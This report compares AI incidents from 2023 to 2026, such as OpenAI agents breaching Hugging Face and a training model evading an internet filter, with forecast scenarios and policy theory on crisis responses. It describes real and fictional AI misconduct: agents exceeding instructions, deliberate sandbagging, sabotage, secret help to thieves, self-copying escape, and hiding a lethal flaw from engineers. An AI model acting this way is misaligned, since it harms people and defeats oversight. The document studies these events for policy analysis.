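# Real AI Incidents of 2023 to 2026 and the Reactions They Drew

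## Incidents, reactions and predictions: what is being compared

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or behaves in a way that the press widely reports as alarming. Companies have responded to such incidents very differently. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot sent users angry, confused messages, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that a model in training had got past the barrier between it and the public internet, and stopped training its most capable models.

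Microsoft launched the chatbot on 7 February (Microsoft, 2023). Ten days later, Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune an exchange in which it wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" at a journalist. Microsoft imposed the limit the same day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave the technical reason that very long sessions can confuse the underlying model. OpenAI's step was much larger. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it stopped the affected run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for those models until it had checked the repair and run further mock attacks on the system. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

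These two cases are too few to establish a trend from small fixes to large ones, and a moody search assistant is a different problem from a model that slips through a network filter. Most of the people who made predictions were also interested in what the public and governments would do. Some wrote narrative scenarios, which are dated, story-like forecasts of how AI and the response to it will unfold. Others argued in general terms that a serious incident will force action, that people will explain incidents away or misdirect their response, or that the response so far has been about right for the harm done. Testing these claims against events requires fixed terms and a consistent way of recording who did what.

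### Terms

Official definitions of an incident are narrower than the one above. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, reserves the word for actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists harm to health (including psychological harm), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Intentional and unintentional misuse both count. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard".

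Legal definitions are stricter. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, calls an incident "serious" if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "critical safety incident" to include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to draw out the behaviour. An evaluation is a staged test of what a model can do or is inclined to do. A developer whose model deceives it in such a test therefore has nothing to report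 under that clause, even if the result is widely covered in the press.

The wider definition suits the question better. Forecasters wrote about alarm at least as much as injury, and a definition that required injury would exclude cases in which people reacted to something that hurt nobody.

In this report, a warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that could lead people to act against a larger danger from AI. An incident can count whether or not people acted, since that is what we need to find out. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases from other technologies, cites a stricter definition under which a warning shot must itself be a global catastrophe. No AI incident from 2023 to 2026 meets that definition. AI Impacts also distinguishes a warning shot from a "fire alarm", an event that creates common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable.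 An incident might worry many people privately and still fail as a fire alarm because none of them can see that the others are worried.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among people's concerns, as distinct from their opinion of it. A voter can tell a pollster that she wants strict rules for AI and then choose a candidate based on housing prices. Attribution is the public's belief that AI caused an event, whether or not it did. If a power station fails and everyone blames AI, attribution is high even if a faulty valve caused the failure. Backlash is hostility to further AI development, which does not include demand for more or better AI. This distinction matters especially after cyberattacks, because a government that responds by buying AI defences is not slowing AI development. Normalisation is the loss of alarm when similar incidents follow one another in small steps.

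### Five kinds of incident

Incidents fall into five kinds, based on what went wrong and where. Three of the examples below come from entries dated 1 December 2026 in the OECD's *AIM*, a monitor that automatically collects and labels news stories.

- A staged test result: OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network in Britain (entry of 1 December 2026).
- A product misbehaving in public: Bing's hostile messages of February 2023.
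- A user harmed: parents from eight US states sued Google, alleging that its Gemini tools in school software damage pupils' education and well-being (entry of 1 December 2026).
- Deliberate misuse: intruders with AI-assisted tools breached Canadian government networks and compromised 125,000 documents (entry of 1 December 2026).
- A system acting outside its limits: in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as tbreak reported. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools.)

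The kinds matter because they differ in who can respond. An injured user, or the user's family, can sue. A staged test has no victim and so no plaintiff. When a hacker uses AI, the police can pursue the hacker rather than the developer. Some of the difference between reactions will come from who could respond rather than from how frightened people were.

Some cases are hard to categorise. OpenAI's models were being tested when they got into Hugging Face, but the case belongs with systems acting outside their limits because it affected another company. Database labels do not settle such cases. The AIM software classified the British test as an incident because the models had gained unauthorised access to protected networks, but the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, and the network was simulated. The same entry also covers AI-powered attacks on the Canadian government,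 which the monitor also lists separately.

### Recording a reaction

Each reaction gets four entries. The first is who acted: a company, a regulator or court, a legislature, an executive (a president, governor or minister) or the public. Statements by company bosses are recorded under the company. The second is the delay in days, counted from the day the event became public, or from the event itself if the actor knew of it sooner, as developers usually do. SB 53 similarly gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

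The third entry is whether the act was binding, meaning that someone other than the actor could enforce it. Neither of the measures at the start of this section was binding. Microsoft said in its announcement that it would look at raising the limits, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. The distinction is becoming less clear, however, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which can turn a company's own promises into legal duties.

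The last thing to compare is what the act was aimed at, and its scope needs to be stated exactly. A month before its September pause, OpenAI had announced an earlier one in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That pause stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI said in a separate post that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", so a headline about a company pausing AI would have been wrong.

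| Reaction | Who acted | Delay | Binding? | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat limits, 17 February 2023 | Company | Within 10 days of launch | No | Length of conversations |
| Two-week training pause, announced 18 August 2026 | Company | Some weeks after the July breach | No | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release |
| Wider training pause, September 2026 | Company | Five or six days; the affected run stopped first | No | Internet access during training, and its monitoring |
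| SB 53, enacted 29 September 2025 | Legislature | No incident named in its findings | Yes, with civil penalties | Large developers' safety plans and incident reports |

One incident can produce several rows. For example, OpenAI halted some uses of its models in research immediately after the Hugging Face breach, and the pause in reinforcement learning was a separate decision.

Introducing a bill and passing a law are also separate reactions. Any legislator can introduce a bill within days of a shocking story, and most of its value may be publicity. It binds nobody until it becomes law. A company's request for legislation is an even weaker reaction. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety rules and also promised to back state laws "until Congress acts", which implies that Congress had not yet acted. The useful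 facts about any bill are the last stage it reached and the date.

Checking when a bill was introduced also helps avoid attributing it to incidents that happened later. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and became law almost nine months later. The AI incidents of that summer therefore cannot explain why the bill was introduced, though one might have helped it pass. The legislature's findings cite an expert report to the governor and testimony at hearings.

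### Limits of the comparison

No real event matches a scenario exactly, because the writer chooses a particular year, fault, number of victims and political climate, and real events share only some of these. Suppose a scenario predicts riots after a disaster, and the closest real event is a near miss that drew little reaction. The forecast has not failed, because the disaster did not happen, but it has not gained support either. The fair test is whether the actors in question did roughly what the forecaster expected after an event that shared the features the forecaster thought decisive.

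The size of the harm is an unreliable guide to which features those are. AI Impacts recorded the date, harm, relevance to the activists' cause and resulting policy for past events in other fields, and an event's harm and relevance often did not match the policy that followed. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, made public in 1997, hurt nobody and had little to do with crops, yet AI Impacts lists it among the events behind Europe's turn against genetically modified organisms. COVID-19 killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on risky virus research. The group is less sure of the cases it did not study in depth, so these are illustrations more than findings, but they are reason enough to record harm and reaction in separate columns.

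Selection is a harder problem. Incidents become famous partly because they drew a reaction, so a study of only famous incidents will overstate how often incidents draw reactions. The large databases do not solve this, since they are built from news. The AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection, showed reports rising by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but TIME attributed part of the rise to growing media coverage. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) held about 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, while their share of all AI news had fallen. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the monitor probably catches only a subset of what happens. The topics that the press covers also change. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the coverage into 14 themes and found that some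 became more prominent, some came and went, and others declined relative to the rest.

Some incidents never reach the press. California exempts the reports that developers file under SB 53 from its public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

Famous cases are still good evidence on some points, such as how fast an actor moved and what it chose to restrict. They are also good evidence of inaction. If legislators did nothing about a notorious event, the bias in the sample cannot explain that, because the sample favors events that drew a reaction.

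Reactions usually have several causes. OpenAI gave two separate reasons for its August pause, the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Nobody outside the company can say whether either alone would have been enough. Sometimes the main cause is a trend that began before the incident. AI Impacts notes that builders had cancelled many planned American nuclear plants, and safety rules were already tightening, before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which is often said to have ended reactor construction in the country.

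OpenAI's September pause in model training shows the difference between a reaction that followed an incident and one that the incident caused. The Associated Press story published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reports that hours before the pause, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. But OpenAI said it paused because, on 20 September, an agent in training had found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service. That fits the company's decision to tie the restart to closing the gap. Companies do choose which reasons to publish, and the Associated Press also described pressure on AI developers from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down. The network failure is therefore the stated cause, while the government website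 incidents came to light in the same week but have no proven link to the pause.

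## What published scenarios said the public and governments would do

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that runs month by month through 2027 and then more loosely into the 2030s. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models grow from unreliable office assistants into systems far beyond human ability. Most of the text concerns technology and the race with China, but it also includes poll figures, votes and specific government measures, so its account of how the public and governments react is unusually easy to check.

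At publication, AI 2027 gave 2027 as the single most likely year for superhuman AI, but the median estimates behind it were somewhat later, and it warned that everything after 2026 was much less grounded than the earlier chapters. An event that comes a year or two late is therefore weak evidence against the scenario.

### Protest, leak and committee

| Date in *AI 2027* | Trigger | Predicted reaction |
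|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Fear that the next models will take people's jobs | A 10,000-person anti-AI protest in Washington |
| February 2027 | China steals the files that make up OpenBrain's best model | The President orders cyberattacks on China's leading AI company; military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheap model that outperforms its typical employee | 25% of the public approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove; rival companies push for regulation and fail |
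| August 2027 | The White House realises how fast AI research is moving | Job training and unemployment insurance, tighter chip export controls, an emergency shutdown system for data centres |
| October 2027 | A newspaper publishes a leaked memo about a misaligned model | Subpoenas, foreign demands for a pause, a joint company and government committee |
| March 2028 (slowdown ending only) | Growing job losses and a presidential primary | Every candidate promises to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders |

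The protest is the only reaction in the table predicted to happen before the end of 2026. Because its predicted cause is fear for jobs, even a march of the predicted size would show little about how people respond to AI incidents.

The leak is the closest thing in the story to a warning shot. By September 2027, OpenBrain relies on a model called Agent-4 for most of its research. An older model that checks Agent-4's work finds that random noise makes Agent-4 better at some safety tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been underperforming on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also keep flagging deception and takeover. Each anomaly could be innocent, but together they suggest misalignment, meaning that the system is pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company's safety researchers set out the case in an internal memo, but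 managers hesitate because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times.

Besides the memo, the newspaper's story reports tests of Agent-4's ability to help make biological weapons and to automate most white-collar jobs. Its readers already distrust AI, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the anger. These other factors make the forecast hard to test. If a real leak about a misaligned model drew little response, a defender of the scenario could reply that the real case lacked the findings about weapons or jobs.

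In AI 2027, Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the safety team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, which India, Israel, Russia and China join. The White House prefers to take more control, so it expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government staff. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and now has proper oversight.

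The two endings of *AI 2027* split at this committee's vote, which is 6–4 in both. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Most Americans favour negotiating with China over a pause, but the President refuses. By December the public mood is optimistic. People remember earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes, none of which came true, and they dismiss anyone who is still worried.

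In the "slowdown" ending, the committee gives way to public pressure and its members' own fears. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, brings in outside researchers, catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts the model down. The public is still not satisfied. Congress passes some payments for displaced workers, similar to those made during the COVID-19 pandemic. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the most advanced projects of five trailing AI companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's net approval, −35% in July and falling towards −40% in August, recovers to about −20% by March 2028.

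The same outrage therefore leads to opposite decisions in the two endings, and the scenario makes no firm prediction about whether public anger can stop a dangerous project. But the authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. Congress doesn't pass a law limiting AI development in 2027 in either ending. According to a footnote, OpenBrain worries only about the executive branch because Congress is too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

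### How many people would call AI the country's main problem

After the leak, 20% of Americans in the story name AI as the most important problem facing the country. In the slowdown ending, this puts AI at the top of Gallup's regular poll on that question for the first time. The poll measures how many people consider AI the top problem, not whether they view it favorably.

A few weeks after publication, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* defended a much lower forecast, that only 4% of people would name AI in the Gallup poll in 2027, even with advanced hacking AIs in existence. The post was a reply to commentators from the group, which Kokotajlo founded. The group expected the most frightening capabilities to stay secret, and it thought the poll's results were very hard to change, even for problems that worry many people. Climate change had scored 1% the month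 before. The post does not give a month for the 4%. That forecast conflicts with the 20% unless it describes the period before the leak, when few outsiders know what the models can do.

The argument from secrecy is weaker than the argument from climate change because it fails as soon as someone discloses an incident. At least one serious case of hacking by AI, the break-in at Hugging Face, became public in the summer of 2026.

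Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the scenario underestimated how much discontent autonomous hacking AIs would cause. Max Harms, another commentator, expected the public not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and AI companies to be more popular than OpenBrain is in the story. The AI Futures Project answered that OpenAI's approval rating was already −24 and would probably get worse as people lost their jobs.

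Another reader, Yitzi, wrote an alternative timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest all slow AI down. The group replied with an example in which a crash, a war and public unrest each have a 30% chance. A story built from the most likely next step would include none of them, because each is less likely than not, even though at least one will probably happen (the chance is about 66% if the three are independent). A scenario of this type can therefore leave out a backlash that its authors consider quite possible.

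Ajeya Cotra, whose work on AI trends Kokotajlo had consulted for an earlier scenario, predicted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the top problem in Gallup's poll for December 2026, up from 1% a year before. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be above 7%. In a poll of 1,000 people, a rise from 1% to 2% is ten more people, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error. Cotra called the measure awkward and would have preferred to track AI's typical rank among issues. Her forecast for the end of 2025 had been somewhat too high.

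She also predicted that optimists about AI would still outnumber pessimists by about 4 percentage points at the end of 2026, though she left more room for a lower figure than for a higher one. The −35% in *AI 2027* is compatible with this because it measures approval of one company, and people can enjoy a product while distrusting the firm that sells it.

Forecasts for a year later are much higher. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, concerns January 2028. The combined estimate has stood at 19.3%, from 136 forecasters, and at 11.7%, from 96. Either would be a large jump from 1%, and the gap between them suggests that forecasters are unsure what would cause it. Metaculus lists reasons for a lower number, among them that immigration reached only 14% in the poll and inflation 9%, although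 respondents may name several problems. Even the lower estimate would put AI above that figure for inflation.

### How an earlier scenario turned out

Kokotajlo has one scenario old enough to check against events. He wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT launched. Collier (2026) went through its predictions with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

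The essay's technical forecasts were largely accurate. It predicted that chatbots would give way to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to groups of agents that check one another's work. It also predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China, but for 2024, two years after they actually came.

Kokotajlo's largest miss was about social change. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and AI-driven censorship from 2024, and expected American liberals and conservatives to be using entirely separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this". In 2021 he thought many technology companies were moderating content in favour of the left, and he predicted that the trend would continue and that a counter-movement would form. Instead the companies largely stopped, and some changed sides. He remains unsure how much covert AI propaganda exists,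 because bot farm operators do not publish their results.

The essay's two predictions about reactions to strange AI behaviour held up better. One was that safety researchers would contrive situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and that people would argue about the confusing results. Collier thought this had happened a lot in 2025. In the essay's example, testers can get models to press a button that kills all humans, but they can also get them to declare that Islam is true. If a model will go along with almost anything, testers may not learn much from seeing it press the button.

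Kokotajlo's other prediction was that chatbots would say embarrassing things about their own feelings and desires. Companies would correct them, at first by having them flatly deny that a language model feels anything, and customers would then push for more interesting answers. Kokotajlo now considers this partly right and thinks he gave market forces too much weight.

On this evidence, Kokotajlo is better at predicting technology than society, so the reactions in *AI 2027* deserve less trust than its technological forecasts. He said that the 2021 essay should count for something but not too much, since *AI 2027* has to get more technological transitions right. One critic, Jan Kulveit, bet the AI Futures Project $800 to its $100 that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than the 2021 essay, as of April 2028.

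### When people die

In *AI 2027* the public turns against OpenBrain even though no one has died. A January 2026 variation on the story, whose writer worked with the AI Futures Project team, begins with deaths. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and commercial pressure pushes all three companies to release new models. A hospital network asks one of these models, made by NeuroMorph, to update the software that dispenses medicines. The model makes the software faster by removing a rarely triggered safety check. Weeks later the flaw lets extra doses through and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's records show that the model had identified the danger but not told the engineers.

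The reaction comes in May and June 2027. Protests break out in several states, where people are already angry about unemployment and suicides linked to AI. NeuroMorph withdraws the model immediately and later raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. The White House puts more federal staff into oversight posts at all three companies. Congress passes a bill that requires developers to give their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for national security tests. It also approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI, but the race between the companies continues.

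This is a bolder claim about legislators than any in *AI 2027*, since four deaths lead to a binding law within about two months. But in the story Congress had already debated the bill for a long time, so the deaths only had to prompt the bill's passage, as an incident might have done for SB 53 in California.

In the later chapters, a memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, as in *AI 2027*, and the President orders that model and a rival company's model to test each other. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but he has Agent-4 shut down in the United States. By then Chinese hackers have stolen a copy with Agent-4's secret help, and in November the model spreads itself across the internet. The United States threatens sanctions on any government that runs it and offers computing power to those that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4.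 By the end of the year the United States and China have signed a treaty that begins by switching off about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

The writer lists a somewhat more competent American government among the story's assumptions, so the shutdown order and the treaty are poor evidence of how a real government would act. They are more useful for showing what a capable government could try.

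The Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk what would change their minds. According to an online discussion of the study, the sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe for humanity at 0.10%. They would raise that to 0.25% if a series of escalating warning shots killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, and to about 1% if an evaluation group found that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

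The 0.25% could mean that no disaster would persuade a sceptic, or that the sceptics expected a disaster on that scale to provoke a strong response, which would make a worse one less likely. The figure also does not measure support for regulation, since a person who thinks extinction very unlikely could still want strict laws after 100,000 deaths. The test result may have had a larger effect because self-copying bears directly on whether people could keep control, while a deadly accident could come from misuse or bad software.

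### The incidents that the scenarios left out

These scenarios focus mostly on models that misbehave inside the companies that built them. The October scandal in *AI 2027* combines a staged test result with a system acting outside its limits, because Agent-4 is sabotaging research and tests and monitoring provide the evidence. An earlier episode, in July 2027, involves only a test result. Outside evaluators find that OpenBrain's new public model could help amateurs design a bioweapon. The government is alarmed, but the text mentions no public reaction to the test.

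In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does not break out of its data centre. The scenario says that an escape would probably do such a model more harm than good, since people would eventually notice, but adds that this could be wrong. Neither *AI 2027* nor the January 2026 variation describes a case like the Hugging Face breach, which can be explained without assuming a long-term plan to take over.

In these scenarios, incidents of AI products misbehaving in public are mostly in the past. *AI 2027* says that by late 2025, real use no longer produces incidents as extreme as Bing's "Sydney" persona or Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Only the 2021 essay gives such embarrassments much of a role, and the companies in it respond by retraining the chatbot.

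The scenarios differ in how much deliberate misuse they depict. The 2021 essay describes a great deal of propaganda. In *AI 2027*, the government worries about the model's bioweapon capability, but terrorists never get to use it, and the country that steals OpenBrain's model wants it for research. In the January 2026 variation, criminals and terrorist groups use Agent-4, and some governments respond by using the same model in cyberdefence and policing.

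The largest gap in these scenarios is their treatment of users harmed by AI. In *AI 2027*, a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend, but no family blames a chatbot for a death. The January 2026 variation mentions suicides in passing, and its four victims are hospital patients who never chose to use AI. Courts play no part in the response in either story's 2027 chapters. A footnote in *AI 2027* rules out both Congress and the courts as checks on OpenBrain.

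## The view that a serious incident will force action

In the January 2026 variation on *AI 2027*, four hospital deaths lead Congress to pass a long-debated bill within about two months. Many people who work on AI policy expect something similar to happen in reality. They think that arguments about future dangers have prompted too little government action, and that a failure everyone can see will prompt more.

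*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, defends this view at length. It argues that binding international rules are close to impossible at present because the United States and China each put national advantage first, smaller powers want access to the technology, and private companies hold most of the information regulators would need. It argues that rapid progress may become feasible only "when the costs of inaction become too great". Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they warn that one could produce bad rules or none, so much of the paper is about what to prepare.

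Some company leaders set a similar condition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that much more significant action may eventually be justified, but that this will depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". A visible failure would supply such evidence and give legislators a specific fault to write rules about.

Both positions rest on the claim that people can know of a danger for years without acting on it, then change their behaviour after one vivid event that adds little to what they know. Officials also find it hard to justify costly rules against a harm that nobody has seen. After an accident, they only have to respond to something that happened, which governments are used to doing.

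### Why a visible failure might come before a fatal one

A serious incident can force action only if people are still able to act afterward. Early writers on AI risk, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, mostly expected no useful warning. A system with the goal of escaping human control would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.

Some writers on AI safety now think a warning is more likely, largely because AI abilities have turned out to be uneven. A model can be an expert programmer and still be poor at judging what people will notice. Such a model might overrate its chances, misunderstand some constraint and fail visibly. Developers also replace their models often, so a model that expects its successor to have different aims might make a clumsy attempt now rather than lose its chance by waiting. Slow or stalled progress would leave more time for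 such attempts before any model could succeed.

The argument depends on how well a model judges its own abilities. A model that knows its weaknesses can still wait, and it has less reason to hurry if it expects to pass its aims on to its successor. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 does show that AI agents can do something serious and visible that falls well short of catastrophe. Whether anyone acts on such a failure is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from other fields.

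### From event to decision

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. He found that statistics about a problem were often not enough to get officials' attention. Kingdon thought the extra push could come from a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's own experience (as recounted in *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021).

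The view that a serious incident will force action is too loose to test. Birkland's 1997 definition of a "potential focusing event" is narrower and covers only events like the earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents he studied in *After Disaster*. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and the harm is concentrated on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

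AI incidents fit this definition unevenly. The Hugging Face breach was sudden, hit an identifiable company and suggested that worse could happen. But developers often learn of an incident before anyone else and have some control over when and how the public hears of it. A series of worrying test results is closer to what Kingdon called an indicator, a measure that shows a problem changing over time.

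The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 illustrates the whole sequence from event to decision. A tanker hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil. News broadcasters could by then send pictures from the site in real time, and Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, doubts that the same spill 20 years earlier would have had as much influence. The pictures showed oil-covered animals in a famous wilderness, which made it easy to present the spill as a failure of policy. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil spill legislation, so it had earlier work to build on. In 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which phased in double hulls for tankers.

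Each step can fail. An event may get little coverage, or people may disagree about what it means. Even if they agree, there may be no workable proposal. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains that officials' attention shifts quickly, while a major policy takes years or decades to develop. Cairney quotes Kingdon's warning that once the opportunity comes, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Kingdon called these short opportunities policy windows and the people who use them policy entrepreneurs. Policy entrepreneurs have usually promoted the same solution for years while waiting for a problem to attach it to.

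Those who benefit from the existing arrangement may also oppose change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes "policy monopolies", a term from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones for stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that deal with it. These arrangements can keep a policy unchanged for a long time, until something breaks them. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* fails at this last step, leading to an oversight committee rather than a law.

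Even a successful response may be narrow. The Exxon Valdez spill led to safer tankers but seems to have prompted little action on fossil fuels in general. Concern about climate change rose soon after the spill, but AI Impacts judges that rise to be mostly unrelated. An AI incident could likewise lead to a good rule about one kind of product without affecting the development of more powerful models.

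### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957. Americans already knew that the Soviets had atomic and hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile that August. Scientists had been asking for more money for over a decade. Vannevar Bush, who ran American research during the Second World War, had proposed a National Science Foundation with an initial budget of $33.5 million. The government set up the foundation but gave it only $3.5 million in its first full year.

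One American admiral dismissed Sputnik as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". The public was more alarmed, since a country that could put a satellite into orbit might be able to launch a larger one carrying nuclear warheads. In less than a year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which greatly increased federal spending on education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget was three times its size before the launch.

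This is strong evidence that an event that hurts no one can change policy quickly. It also supports the point about preparation, because the foundation already existed and Congress only had to enlarge it. But the United States responded by speeding up. That is worrying for people who want an AI incident to produce restraint, especially if the incident involves a Chinese system that is better than the American ones. Governments might then spend more on AI and regulate it less.

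### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Further mechanical faults and operator mistakes made things worse, and part of the reactor core melted. The plant released very little radiation and nobody died at the time, yet about 140,000 people chose to leave the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. Many people therefore already had an interpretation when the accident happened, and conflicting official statements made it more believable.

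When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, regulators already knew that nuclear plants were dangerous, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was four years old. President Carter set up the Kemeny Commission to investigate, and its report led the regulator to reform operator training, emergency planning and the way equipment design accounted for human error. That December, about nine months after the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and let members compare their results.

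Regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. This is the best-known consequence of the accident, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because cancellations and tighter rules came first. The changes in training and inspection are better evidence, since they came soon afterwards and dealt with faults the accident had exposed.

Other governments asked for the American reports, and France and the Netherlands sent observers, but no treaty followed. The accident had harmed nobody abroad, and the United States could correct the faults on its own. The UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed its safety standards but left them voluntary. In 1982 it began inspecting plants at the invitation of their governments.

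### What international action takes

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months, states had agreed two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them deal with it. States could move this quickly because the IAEA had the technical and legal staff to draft a treaty and the Soviet Union was already a member.

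Wilkinson and colleagues set out to explain why some crises lead to this kind of agreement. They studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and, as a cautionary tale, COVID-19. They conclude that four factors decide how far a crisis produces effective governance:

- **Framing.** People have to see the event as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure.
- **Authority.** Somebody must be able to decide quickly, and others must accept the decision as legitimate.
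- **Existing channels.** Laws, forums or emergency procedures have to be in place already, because crises rarely create them from scratch.
- **Incentives.** Enough of the important actors must gain from the reform to keep it going once attention has moved on.

The 2008 financial crisis met most of these conditions. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the means to act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board out of an older forum and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

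WannaCry, a malicious program that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but Wilkinson and colleagues found little change in international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan for responding.

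Three case studies cannot prove that all four factors are necessary, and Wilkinson and colleagues say only that strengthening any of them would help. Still, most of the factors are currently weak for AI. No international body has the technical expertise and standing on AI that the IAEA had on nuclear power in 1986. Causes will often be harder to establish too. Investigators could trace the fallout to one Soviet reactor, whereas an AI failure might be due to the model, the company that installed it or the person using it. On this evidence, a serious AI incident is much more likely to change national law than to produce a treaty.

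### Are these only the successes?

These older cases have the same selection problem as famous AI incidents. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its reactors, but internationally the accident led only to a non-binding plan. School shootings in the United States attract intense attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that when an issue is bitterly contested, each side may flood the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event.

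Birkland admits that his theory is retrospective, since nobody can know how influential an event was until its effects appear. This risks circular reasoning, because if a disaster changes nothing, a defender of the theory can always say that it was not really a focusing event.

A shock is also evidently not always needed for governments to act. States negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties before any major disaster in either place, and California passed SB 53, whose findings do not name an AI incident.

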